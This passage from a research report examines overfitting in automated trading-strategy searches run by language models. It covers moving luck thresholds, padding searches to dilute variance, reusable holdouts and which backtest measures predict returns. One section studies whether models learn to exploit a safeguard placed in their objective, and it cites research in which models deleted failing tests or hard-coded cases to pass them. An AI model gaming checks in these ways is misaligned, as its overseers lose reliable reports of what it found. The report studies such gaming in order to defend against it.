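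In a longer test on the 39 funds, Gencay evaluated time-series momentum, a well-known strategy that holds assets that have been rising. It earned 55% over nine years, but its Sharpe ratio of 0.49 gives a t-statistic of only about 1.5. A portfolio with random weights had a higher Sharpe ratio, 0.55, over the same period. A profit on unseen data, even over nine years, is therefore weak evidence of skill on its own.

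Gencay points out that high-frequency traders can gather enough evidence in months because they make thousands of trades a day. But frequent trading helps only if it raises the annual Sharpe ratio. At an annual ratio of 6, a strategy reaches an expected t-statistic of 2 in about six weeks.

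## Whether a search can exploit a safeguard placed in its own objective

If a researcher corrects for luck only after a search, the search may use its whole budget on candidates that could never pass the correction. Designers of composite scores prefer to put the safeguard in the objective, where it can guide the search from the start. Supporters of the two approaches disagree first about whether a safeguard still protects against luck once the search rewards candidates for satisfying it.

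Goodhart's law gives some reason to doubt that a safeguard will keep working once a search optimizes for it. In the GT-Score, for example, a strategy can raise the significance term just by trading more often. If a safeguard depends on the record of the whole search rather than on a single strategy, the search program can also weaken it by adding candidates that have no chance of winning.

### A luck threshold that moves with the search

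Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, took the luck threshold from the deflated Sharpe ratio and moved it inside the search loop of his earlier study. After every backtest, his system recalculates

B = √V × K(N)

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios in the trial ledger so far, and N is the number of trials. A new candidate becomes the chosen strategy only if its score beats the best so far and exceeds B, which is calculated with the candidate's own score included. When the search ends, the system rechecks the chosen strategy against the final threshold. If no strategy passes, it reports "no certifiable discovery".

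This gate is more lenient than the test in the earlier study, which required a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95. A strategy that scores exactly B has a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.5. The winner of the earlier 102-trial search failed that test but would pass this gate, because it scored above the luck threshold. B is the average best score that luck produces, so the best score in a search often exceeds it by luck alone. With 100 independent, worthless candidates whose scores centre on zero, the best would pass roughly 40% of the time.

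### How mediocre candidates lower the threshold

More trials give luck more chances, so each new trial ought to raise the threshold. K(N) does rise with every trial, but V can fall. The variance of N scores is

V = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (N − 1)

where sᵢ is the score of candidate i and s̄ is the average score. A new candidate that scores exactly s̄ adds nothing to the sum but adds 1 to the denominator. It therefore multiplies √V by √((N − 1)/N), a fall of about 1/(2N). K(N) is roughly √(2 ln N), which rises by a fraction of about 1/(2N ln N). The net change in the threshold, as a fraction, is about

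−(1/(2N)) × (1 − 1/ln N)

This is negative whenever N is above 2.718. Gençay calls the effect variance dilution. With 30 trials in the ledger, adding one more at the average lowers √V by 1.7% and raises K by about 0.65%, so the threshold falls by about 1%.

The effect accumulates. If a search adds thirty candidates exactly at the average to thirty existing ones, √V is multiplied by √(29/59), or 0.70, and K rises from 2.07 to 2.35, a factor of 1.13. Together, these changes lower the threshold by about 21%.

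Suppose the first 30 candidates have an average Sharpe ratio of zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the best of them scores 0.90. The threshold is 1.04, so the best candidate fails. Adding 30 mediocre candidates lowers the threshold to 0.82. The search then tries a slight variation on its best strategy, and the variation scores 0.91. Including that score raises the threshold to about 0.86, so the variation passes. It is hardly better than the original, and its result should be less convincing because it is the best of 61 candidates instead of 30.

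The extra candidates only need to be close to average. With 30 trials in the ledger, adding any score within about 0.8 standard deviations of the average lowers the threshold, and more than half of normally distributed scores fall in that range. In an ordinary search, occasional extreme scores offset this, so V stays roughly constant over time and the threshold rises with K. For example, a candidate three standard deviations below the average raises the threshold by about 13%. A search exploits the threshold by adding mediocre candidates and avoiding extreme ones.

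### Two defences and the incentive that remains

Gençay tested two defences. The first, a variance floor, stops the system from using a value of V below a fixed minimum. He used the ledgers of eight earlier searches to set this minimum at 0.12, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.35. The second stops the threshold from falling by always using the highest value it has reached so far. The table applies both defences to the example, assuming that the threshold's highest value in the first 30 trials is 1.04.

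| Trials in the ledger | Plain threshold | With variance floor | Threshold that may never fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 varied candidates | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| The same, plus 30 at the average | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| The same, plus 60 at the average | 0.71 | 0.86 | 1.04 |

The first thirty additions leave the standard deviation just above 0.35, so the floor doesn't affect them. After that, the V used in the calculation can't fall any further, so more padding raises the threshold through K. A threshold that can't fall would therefore prevent the exploit, which the floor only limits.

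Even then, a search can benefit from adding filler. Once it has a strategy that passes, any extreme new score, good or bad, could permanently raise the threshold and make that strategy fail the final check. Mediocre candidates are unlikely to do this. Gençay considers this incentive limited, because filler uses up the budget and can never set a new record. But the incentive still discourages the exploration that the budget is meant for. A single disastrous candidate early on could also raise the threshold for every good strategy that follows.

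Counting only independent trials might seem a better solution, since near-duplicates make N misleadingly large. One formula for the effective number of trials, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ̄)

where ρ̄ is the average correlation between pairs of trials. With 100 trials and an average correlation of 0.05, N_eff is about 17. Now suppose the search adds thirty near-identical strategies with average scores. Using the raw count, the threshold falls by about 9%. Using the effective count, it falls by about 26%, because the copies raise the average correlation and reduce N_eff to about 9. Gençay therefore uses the raw count during the search and calculates the effective one only afterwards.

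### What 53 searches reported

Gençay fixed the main settings, comparisons and decision rules before running the searches, and committed to reporting a null result if the gate made no difference. In each search, GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 could propose up to 100 strategies. The main experiments used the large US shares and exchange-traded funds from his earlier study. He later added an exploratory set of six searches that could also use data from company accounts.

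All 16 searches without the gate reported a strategy, while 36 of the 37 with the gate reported no certifiable discovery. To compare the two groups on equal terms, Gençay also tested the strategy each gated search would otherwise have reported. This was the last candidate to pass at its own evaluation or, if none had passed, the initial strategy.

| Data and model | Median out-of-sample Sharpe ratio, no gate | Median out-of-sample Sharpe ratio, gate |
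|---|---|---|
| US shares, GPT-4.1 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| US shares, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Exchange-traded funds, GPT-4.1 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Company accounts, GPT-4.1 (exploratory) | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The gate changed whether the system recommended the strategies it found, but it did not lead the searches to better ones. Every out-of-sample 95% confidence interval included zero, so none of the results contradicts a refusal to recommend. They don't strongly support a refusal either, because the intervals typically extended about 0.9 on each side of the estimate. Even a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.77, which would be well worth having, would usually produce an interval that includes zero.

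The one strategy that passed came from the search with the strongest in-sample record. The strategy's out-of-sample Sharpe ratio was 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54. Gençay takes this as a sign that the gate discriminates between strategies. It shows that the gate can accept a strategy, but one case is too few to show that it accepts the right ones.

The gate also rejected winners far more often than its formula implies, since about 40% of purely lucky winners should pass. Near-duplicate trials probably explain much of this. About 100 trials in these searches were equivalent to 10 to 32 independent ones by the Kish formula, and to only 6 to 8 by an eigenvalue-based method. The luckiest of seven independent candidates should score about 1.4 standard deviations above the average, but the threshold for 100 requires about 2.5.

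Nobody knows how many good strategies such a gate would reject, because Gençay did not plant a strategy with a real edge in any of the searches. A rough calculation suggests the number could be large. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 would pass the 1.21 threshold from his earlier search only about a third of the time on five years of data. Planting strategies of known quality would let researchers measure these wrong rejections directly.

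The same gap affects his results on when to stop the search. One rule ended it once the threshold had been at or above the best score for three trials in a row. The search stopped after 8 or 9 trials, costing about $0.10 instead of $1.80, and also reported no discovery. Stopping early saves money if there is nothing to find, but a search that stops after nine trials will miss a good strategy that it would have found on the fiftieth.

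Another rule gave each search a budget of 100 points. Each trial used one point, and each candidate that passed when it was evaluated earned 20. A search could in principle use padding to lower the threshold, earn points when a candidate passed, and use those points for more padding. But each of the three searches under this rule earned one reward, for a candidate that failed the final check, and all three ran to the 100-candidate limit.

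### Whether a language model learns the exploit

Gençay measured variance dilution by replaying 12 recorded searches and inserting 30 near-average candidates after the 30th trial. The plain threshold fell every time, by a median of 0.18. The variance floor reduced the median fall to 0.05, and a rule that the threshold may never fall prevented it entirely. After the padding, a candidate passed in four of the 12 searches under the plain threshold, compared with one under each defence. Under the points rule, the padding always lost more points than it gained, because it used up 30 points and a candidate could earn at most 20 by passing.

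This shows that the exploit works when a script carries it out, but not whether a language model would discover it. Gençay varied what GPT-4.1 could see between trials, then measured the share of candidates whose returns had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of an earlier candidate.

| What the model could see | Threshold | Median share of near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Raw backtest results | Plain | 0.65 |
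| Raw results, the threshold and the number of trials | Plain | 0.69 |
| Raw results, the threshold and the number of trials | May never fall | 0.64 |
| Only whether the best score rose by at least 0.10 | Plain | 0.64 |

Near-duplicates became more common only when the model was shown a threshold that could fall. Gençay had predicted that the effect would depend on the type of threshold, but not whether showing it would raise or lower the number of duplicates. The difference is four percentage points with three searches per row, and it shrinks to one point or less if the cut-off for a near-duplicate is 0.90 or 0.99. The choice of model mattered much more. Claude Sonnet 5 produced near-duplicates at a rate of 0.44 in the one version of this experiment it was tested in, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4.1.

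The share of near-duplicates is also an imperfect sign of the exploit. A slight variation on the best strategy counts as a near-duplicate, but its score is far above the average, so it tends to raise the threshold. Padding lowers the threshold because its scores are average, whether or not the strategies resemble one another. The number of candidates that lowered the threshold would be a better measure.

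There is therefore little evidence that these models learned to dilute the variance. Gençay points to research in which language models with access to software tests deleted the failing tests or wrote special cases to pass them. His system gave the models fewer opportunities, because they could only propose strategies built from approved features and could not edit the ledger. Others can check how the system applied the rules, because he published the full record of every search and a program that recalculates each decision.

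### Validation data that wears out

A search can also exploit validation data if its objective includes results from the validation period, as the *EVOQUANT* acceptance rule does. Later candidates then start to fit the chance patterns of that period too.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how large this effect can be. They generated random data with 10,000 variables and a random yes-or-no label, so no method could predict the label with a true accuracy above 50%. They split the data into a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 observations each, and kept only variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each. A predictor built from 500 of these variables was over 63% accurate on the holdout set but about 50% accurate on fresh data.

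Their solution, the reusable holdout, limits what each check reveals. Suppose an analyst wants to know how often a trading rule correctly predicts the market's direction.

1. A program calculates the rule's accuracy on both the training data and the holdout data.
2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, such as four percentage points, the program returns the training figure. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
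3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout figure with a small random error and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds a random amount to the threshold. This technique comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing individual records. If no single observation has much effect on the answers, the analyst can't learn much about the sample's quirks. The number of questions the program can answer accurately grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as relatively few of those questions reveal overfitting. In the experiment with random data, its answers stayed close to the true accuracy. In a second experiment, where 20 variables did predict the label, the analyst could still find a good predictor.

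Trading data are a poor fit for this method. Its guarantee assumes that observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, but market volatility comes in clusters and conditions change. The guarantee also covers averages of quantities between 0 and 1, such as the share of correct predictions, so it does not directly apply to a Sharpe ratio.

The amount of data is an even bigger problem. Suppose the analyst asks 100 questions, wants every answer to be within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, and sets the budget at one. The formula in the proof then requires about 1.4 million independent observations. Five years of trading provide about 1,258 days. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the constants in the proof for practical use, and their experiments worked with much less data. But a researcher who uses the method on a few years of daily prices has no formal guarantee.

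*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly and use their position on a public leaderboard to improve. Its algorithm releases a new score only when a submission beats the entrant's best by at least a set step, and it rounds that score. If the best score so far is 0.80 and the step is 0.10, a submission that scores 0.85 leaves the published score at 0.80, while one that scores 0.93 raises it to 0.90. This prevents an entrant from building a false lead out of many small, lucky gains. Blum and Hardt report that the algorithm withstood deliberate attacks and remained useful on real submissions to a Kaggle competition. Gençay's most restricted form of feedback is based on this algorithm.

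According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), the Ladder's guarantee depends on the length of the shortest description of all its answers. In a simplified version, suppose a search can make up to 100 yes-or-no queries about the validation data, and the program stops after three yeses. Only 166,751 sequences of answers are possible. If the answers are the search's only information about the validation data, it can end with at most 166,751 different strategies.

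A researcher can correct for that number. To keep the chance of a false pass at 5%, the final strategy must score about 5.0 standard errors above zero, which over five years means a Sharpe ratio of about 2.2. For 100 strategies chosen in advance, the figures are 3.3 and 1.5. The threshold for the search is higher because it allows for the worst case of how the search could react to its results. Without a limit on yeses, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences and the correction would be far larger.

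Limiting feedback protects less well if one entrant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts, and with the inverse cube of the permitted error. Restarting a trading search is much like opening a new account, so a researcher who runs 20 searches against the same validation period and keeps the best result would need about 20 times as much data for the same guarantee.

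### Safeguards that ignore the number of trials

Most safeguards inside automated searches don't depend on the number of trials at all. Tang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAgent*, built a language-model system that searches for share-ranking formulas. It scores each formula on its predictive performance minus a penalty:

Penalty = λ × (α₁ × length + α₂ × number of adjustable settings + α₃ × ER)

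The constants set the strength of each part. ER combines three further measures: similarity to known formulas, agreement with a stated economic hypothesis, and the number of data series the formula uses.

To measure similarity, the system represents each formula as a tree, with operations such as division at the branching points and data such as price or volume at the ends. It then finds the largest piece that the new formula shares with any formula in a library, such as the *101 Formulaic Alphas* collection. The system uses the language model a second time to rate how well the hypothesis, the description and the formula match. As printed, ER adds this rating to the penalty, so a better match would lower the formula's score. This is presumably a mistake, since Tang and colleagues intend to reward a better match.

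The penalties seem to improve what the search finds. Tang and colleagues report that 29% of the formulas generated with the penalties had exceptional returns, compared with 16% without them. They define exceptional as the top 5% of all generated formulas. Both figures seem too high for that definition, unless they counted something else, such as rounds with at least one success. After trading fees, the system's portfolios beat their benchmarks by 11.0% a year in China and 8.7% in the United States in the test period from 2021 to 2024.

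But these penalties are the same for the first formula as for the ten-thousandth, so a short, original formula with a plausible explanation can still have the best score of 10,000 by luck. A search can also satisfy the originality measure without finding anything new. Ranking shares by today's volume divided by its average gives the same order as ranking them by the logarithm of today's volume minus the logarithm of its average. The two formulas have different trees, so the second may appear more original. The length penalty discourages such rewriting, but only if its weight is large enough. A rule requiring originality would not prevent variance dilution either, because an entirely new formula can still have an average score.

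Unlike Gençay's moving threshold, the fixed hurdle in *Beyond Prompting*, a t-statistic of 3.0, can't be lowered by padding. But it also can't rise as Gençay's can, so a search can eventually pass just by continuing. Huang and Fan, who developed the factor-searching agents in that study, describe the hurdle as a practical substitute for the deflated Sharpe ratio that implicitly accounts for hidden trials, but it can't account for them because it is the same after ten trials as after 10,000.

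They also require the language model to give an economic reason for each factor as it writes the formula, and argue that this reduces the number of spurious candidates before any testing. It may, but the same model supplies both the factor and the reason. For example, the model explained lagged flow pressure, a factor that lost money out-of-sample, as a test of whether price pressure "reverses or persists", which would fit either result.

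Despite these weaknesses, the search appears to have found some real patterns. The agents chose 12 factors using data up to 2020. Between 2021 and 2024, five of them still had t-statistics above 3 after Huang and Fan adjusted their returns for six standard factors. A genuine factor that only just reached 3 on the 17 years of selection data would typically reach about 1.5 over those four years, so five results above 3 are very unlikely to be luck alone. Four of the others had t-statistics between 0.5 and 1. These figures exclude trading costs, and the combined portfolio replaced more than its full value every day.

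## Which backtest measures predict later performance

The second disagreement about composite scores is over which terms belong in them, since even a safeguard that no search can exploit is useless if it measures something unrelated to later performance. Designers usually justify a term by the behaviour it discourages, such as deep drawdowns or infrequent trading. The stricter view is that a term should be included only if it predicts how strategies perform after the search.

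To test whether backtest measures predict later performance, researchers freeze a set of strategies, wait for new data, and regress the strategies' performance on that data against each measure. They usually report R², the share of the variation in later performance that the measure accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

### The 888 Quantopian algorithms

Quantopian was a website where the public could write and backtest trading programs. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, studied 888 of these programs. The site's terms did not let the researchers read the code, but they could see when each author had last edited it. They reran each program on the prices since that date, which gave at least six months of data that the author could not have used.

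In a study of 888 strategies, Wiecki and colleagues report that the backtest Sharpe ratio accounted for about 2% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios. They also report that volatility, maximum drawdown and hedging (holding positions that offset each other's risk) had significant predictive value. But with this many strategies, even a weak relationship can be statistically significant. For example, an R² of 0.02 is a correlation of 0.14, which would have a t-statistic of about 4 if the strategies were independent.

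Much of this weakness may come from the short test period. Over six months, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1.4. Suppose true Sharpe ratios vary between strategies with a standard deviation of 0.5. Someone who knew every true ratio could predict only 11% of the variation in six-month results, and an unbiased five-year backtest could predict about 6%. The observed 2% is lower, but it doesn't show that backtests contain no information.

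The team also used DataRobot's software to train machine-learning models on 58 features of each backtest, and Wiecki describes the results in a guest post for the company. The best model had an R² of 0.17 on the 20% of strategies held out of training. The most informative features included the tail ratio (the 95th percentile of daily returns divided by the 5th), kurtosis and the number of backtests the strategy's author had run. The ten strategies the model ranked highest did better on later data than the ten with the highest backtest Sharpe ratios.

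An R² of 0.17 is still modest. It reduces the typical prediction error by about 9%, compared with 1% for the Sharpe ratio alone. The held-back strategies also don't test the model on a new period. Wiecki and colleagues ran every program up to the same day, so all the later records share at least the final six months. If hedged strategies happened to do well in those months, a model fitted to the training group could also predict well in the held-back group, even if the pattern didn't last.

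The sample probably includes both authors who stopped editing because they were satisfied and authors who had given up, and the two groups' strategies might perform differently. The later results are also simulations, so an error in how the simulator filled orders would affect both periods.

Wiecki and colleagues found that the more an author had backtested a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest. The K(N) formula predicts this, but a larger shortfall need not mean a worse strategy. Suppose one author tries 5 versions and gets a backtest Sharpe ratio of 0.8, while another tries 200 and gets 1.8. If both strategies later have a ratio of 0.3, the amount of backtesting predicts the shortfall but doesn't help you choose between them. The number of trials is therefore most useful for discounting the backtest result, as the deflated Sharpe ratio does.

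### Strategies that banks sold to investors

*Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2016) studied 215 alternative-beta strategies promoted by global investment banks. These strategies follow fixed rules to exploit well-known sources of return, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep rising. Each has a live record that begins on the day a bank launches it.

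The median strategy's Sharpe ratio fell by 73% between the backtest and live trading. LeCompte, in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, gives the median ratios as 1.20 and 0.31. The percentage fall was over 30 points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. This supports a larger discount for complex strategies, but it concerns the shortfall from the backtest rather than the level of live performance. A complex strategy whose Sharpe ratio falls by 85% from 2.0 ends at 0.30, the same as a simple one whose ratio falls by 50% from 0.6.

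Suhonen and colleagues chose the 215 strategies from a database of about 3,000, keeping those with enough data, according to *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), a Mathematical Investor blog post by some of the developers of the deflated Sharpe ratio. The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6 years. If banks had already withdrawn their worst strategies, the sample would make live performance look better than it was.

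The live Sharpe ratio was negative for 65 of the strategies, or 30%. Some of these may have been good strategies that were unlucky. If every strategy had a true ratio of 0.31, luck alone would give about 25% of them a negative ratio over 4.6 years.

Market conditions may also explain part of the fall. The live records ended in 2015, so a typical one began around 2011, after the 2008 crisis. When Suhonen and colleagues used three-year windows instead of the full records, the median fall was 62%, according to Mathematical Investor.

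The preprint *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) directly examines the effect of market conditions, using data on 1,726 strategies that ten institutions sold between 2009 and 2025. The data came from Liu's employer, an asset manager. Liu scaled each strategy's return to 10% volatility, so a 4% return corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.4. The average return fell from 4.1% in the year before launch to 1.0% in the year after.

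Strategies with better returns before launch also tended to have better returns afterwards, but little of that relationship remained once Liu subtracted the average return of similar strategies. For example, if a momentum strategy gained 9% in a year when other momentum strategies averaged 8%, its adjusted return was one percentage point. Liu also sorted the strategies by how well their type had been doing before launch, compared with its long-run average. Returns fell after launch by over four percentage points more in the top fifth than in the bottom fifth.

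For a composite score, this suggests measuring excess return against similar strategies as well as against buy-and-hold. Otherwise, a search over a period when momentum did well would raise the score of every momentum rule.

However, Liu's main predictor was performance in the last 6 or 12 months of the backtest. A Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1, so it should be a poor predictor even for a good strategy. The result is therefore weaker evidence about whether a full backtest, which averaged 13.7 years in this sample, predicts later performance.

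The data exclude strategies that the institutions never launched, so the measured decline seems more likely to be an upper bound than a lower bound. If institutions launched the strategies with the luckiest backtests, luck would have inflated the rejected strategies' backtests less, and their performance would have declined less. Liu, however, considers the measured decline a lower bound because of the same exclusion.

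### Separating overfitting from competition

A strategy can also do worse than its backtest because other traders discover it. Their buying raises share prices before the strategy buys, which reduces its return. This competition weakens a real pattern, unlike overfitting, where the pattern was never as strong as it looked.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used publication dates to separate the two. They rebuilt 97 predictors of share returns from 80 academic studies. For each predictor, they measured the return from buying the fifth of shares it ranked highest and betting against the fifth it ranked lowest. They then compared returns during the years the original study covered, between the end of its data and publication (56 months on average), and after publication.

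McLean and Pontiff found that, compared with the original sample, predictors' returns were 26% lower between the end of that sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Overfitting should appear in full as soon as the original data end, so it can explain at most the 26% fall. Some traders may have read early drafts, so competition may also have caused part of that fall. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the predictors from the publications.

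Stronger predictors declined more. For the period before publication, their regression implies, in per cent a month,

Later return = 0.157 + 0.468 × backtest return

A predictor that earned 1.0% a month in the backtest would later earn about 0.63%, while one that earned 0.3% would still earn about 0.3%. The stronger predictor would lose over a third of its return but still earn about twice as much as the weaker one. Higher backtest returns therefore predicted higher later returns here, but each extra percentage point in the backtest added less than half a point later.

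The backtests in the original studies were probably more informative than Quantopian's because they covered an average of 27 years. All 97 predictors had also passed a significance test and peer review. Overfitting should cause a much larger decline than 26% in a search that tests thousands of rules on five years of data.

McLean and Pontiff found higher returns, before trading costs, among predictors that relied on illiquid or volatile shares, which are expensive or risky for competitors to trade. A search whose score has no term for trading costs will therefore tend to select patterns that persisted because they were too expensive to exploit.

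Predictors built only from prices and trading volumes declined the most after publication, although the difference from other types was not significant. Most of the searches in this report use the same kind of data. Keeping a strategy secret may not protect it if other people's programs can find it too.

### Language-model traders over two decades

Researchers can also test a published strategy on a much longer history than its designers used. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* for FinMem and FinAgent, two programs that use a language model to decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a share. The original tests covered about six months and five or six well-known shares.

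The results were hard to reproduce even on the original dates. FinMem reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for Tesla shares, but Li and colleagues got 0.93 with the language model GPT-4o-mini and 0.40 with GPT-4o. Because the test covered six months, even the reported 2.68 was less than two standard errors above zero.

They then tested the programs on data from 2004 to 2024, using several fixed methods to choose shares from the S&P 500's members at the time. Each method was tested on 63 to 91 shares, including companies that later left the market. The table gives average Sharpe ratios.

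| Test | Buy-and-hold | FinAgent | FinMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares chosen at random | 0.32 | 0.09 | −0.25 |
| Shares with strong recent returns | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Years when the S&P 500 rose at least 20% | 0.61 | 0.12 | −0.19 |
| Years when it fell at least 20% | −0.28 | −0.38 | −0.97 |

Li and colleagues report significance tests for three selection methods, and buy-and-hold did significantly better than both programs in all three. They conclude that the programs took too little risk in rising markets and too much in falling ones. The conclusion about falling markets rests on very little data, because the index appears to have fallen by 20% in only one calendar year of the period, 2008.

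These results come from a longer backtest rather than live trading. The language models may have read about these companies during training, which should have helped them, so Li and colleagues reasonably argue that such leakage can't explain why the programs did badly. But the results cover only two designs, both of which use a language model to make each trade. A search that uses a language model to write fixed rules could do better or worse.

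The main lesson for composite scores is that their terms should be calculated from long and varied data. A term calculated from six months of one popular share may be a poor predictor of performance for other shares or in other years, however sophisticated the formula.

### Predicting risk and predicting return

A backtest can measure a strategy's risk much more precisely than its return. The standard error of an average annual return is σ/√y, where σ is annual volatility and y is the number of years. As with the Sharpe ratio, more frequent data don't reduce it. The standard error of volatility is about σ/√(2n), where n is the number of returns, so using daily data makes it much smaller. The table shows both standard errors for a strategy with a volatility of 10%, assuming independent, normally distributed returns.

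| Years of daily data | Standard error of annual return | Standard error of volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 points | 0.4 points |
| 5 | 4.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 20 | 2.2 points | 0.1 points |

Real markets have extreme days and changing volatility, so the volatility errors in the last column are too small. Even if those errors were five times as large, one year of data would measure volatility to within about two percentage points, compared with ten for return. Volatility also depends partly on position size and choice of assets, which stay the same if the strategy's rules do.

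A measure that predicts risk may not predict return at all. Suppose two strategies have backtest volatilities of 5% and 20%. The second will probably remain riskier, but you can't tell from their volatilities which will earn more. Volatility is still useful to an owner who can't afford a large loss.

The Quantopian results don't separate these two uses, because the later Sharpe ratio combines return and risk. For example, volatility could predict the later Sharpe ratio if less volatile strategies earned as much as more volatile ones. But a search can lower volatility by halving every position, which leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged, so rewarding low volatility would favour small positions instead of better strategies.

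Neither volatility nor maximum drawdown can predict a crash that the backtest doesn't contain, as the crash-free record described earlier shows.

### Setting the weights

If the purpose of a score is to predict later performance, its weights should come from a regression on strategies whose later performance is known. The regression has to include all the terms together, because they overlap. Suppose the backtest Sharpe ratio has a correlation of 0.14 with later performance, a second measure has a correlation of 0.20, and the two have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. With both measures in standard deviations, the best weights are

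Sharpe ratio: (0.14 − 0.6 × 0.20) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.03

Second measure: (0.20 − 0.6 × 0.14) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.18

The Sharpe ratio gets almost no weight because the second measure already captures most of what it predicts. Even with 888 independent strategies, the standard error of each weight would be about 0.04, so a researcher couldn't distinguish the Sharpe ratio's weight from zero. No study here supports weights as precise as 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

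A term that rewards steadiness or significance as a sign of future return needs evidence that it predicts return. Terms that predict risk don't need to pass that test, because the designer can use them to set position sizes or limit losses to what the owner can afford. The GT-Score contains both kinds of term, and its out-of-sample returns were no higher than those of simpler objectives. Trading costs don't need a weight if the simulator already subtracts them.

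A strategy's correlation with others in the portfolio can also deserve weight, even if it doesn't predict the strategy's own return. Eight uncorrelated strategies with equal volatility and Sharpe ratios of 0.31, the live median in the alternative-beta study, would have a combined Sharpe ratio of about 0.88.

Regression weights are also subject to Goodhart's law, so they can stop predicting later performance once a search uses them. Quantopian users could see their strategies' Sharpe ratios and probably edited the strategies to raise them, which would have made the ratio a weaker predictor. Few users are likely to have tried to improve their tail ratio, but it could become as uninformative as the Sharpe ratio if a search maximised it.

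The safest source of weights is therefore the search itself. A researcher could freeze a random sample of candidates from the trial ledger, including ones that scored badly, and test them on new data. With 200 independent candidates, the correlation between each backtest measure and later performance would have a standard error of about 0.07, just small enough to detect a correlation as weak as the one for Quantopian's backtest Sharpe ratio. She would probably need many more candidates, because those in an evolutionary search resemble one another. She would also have to repeat the test in a different market period.
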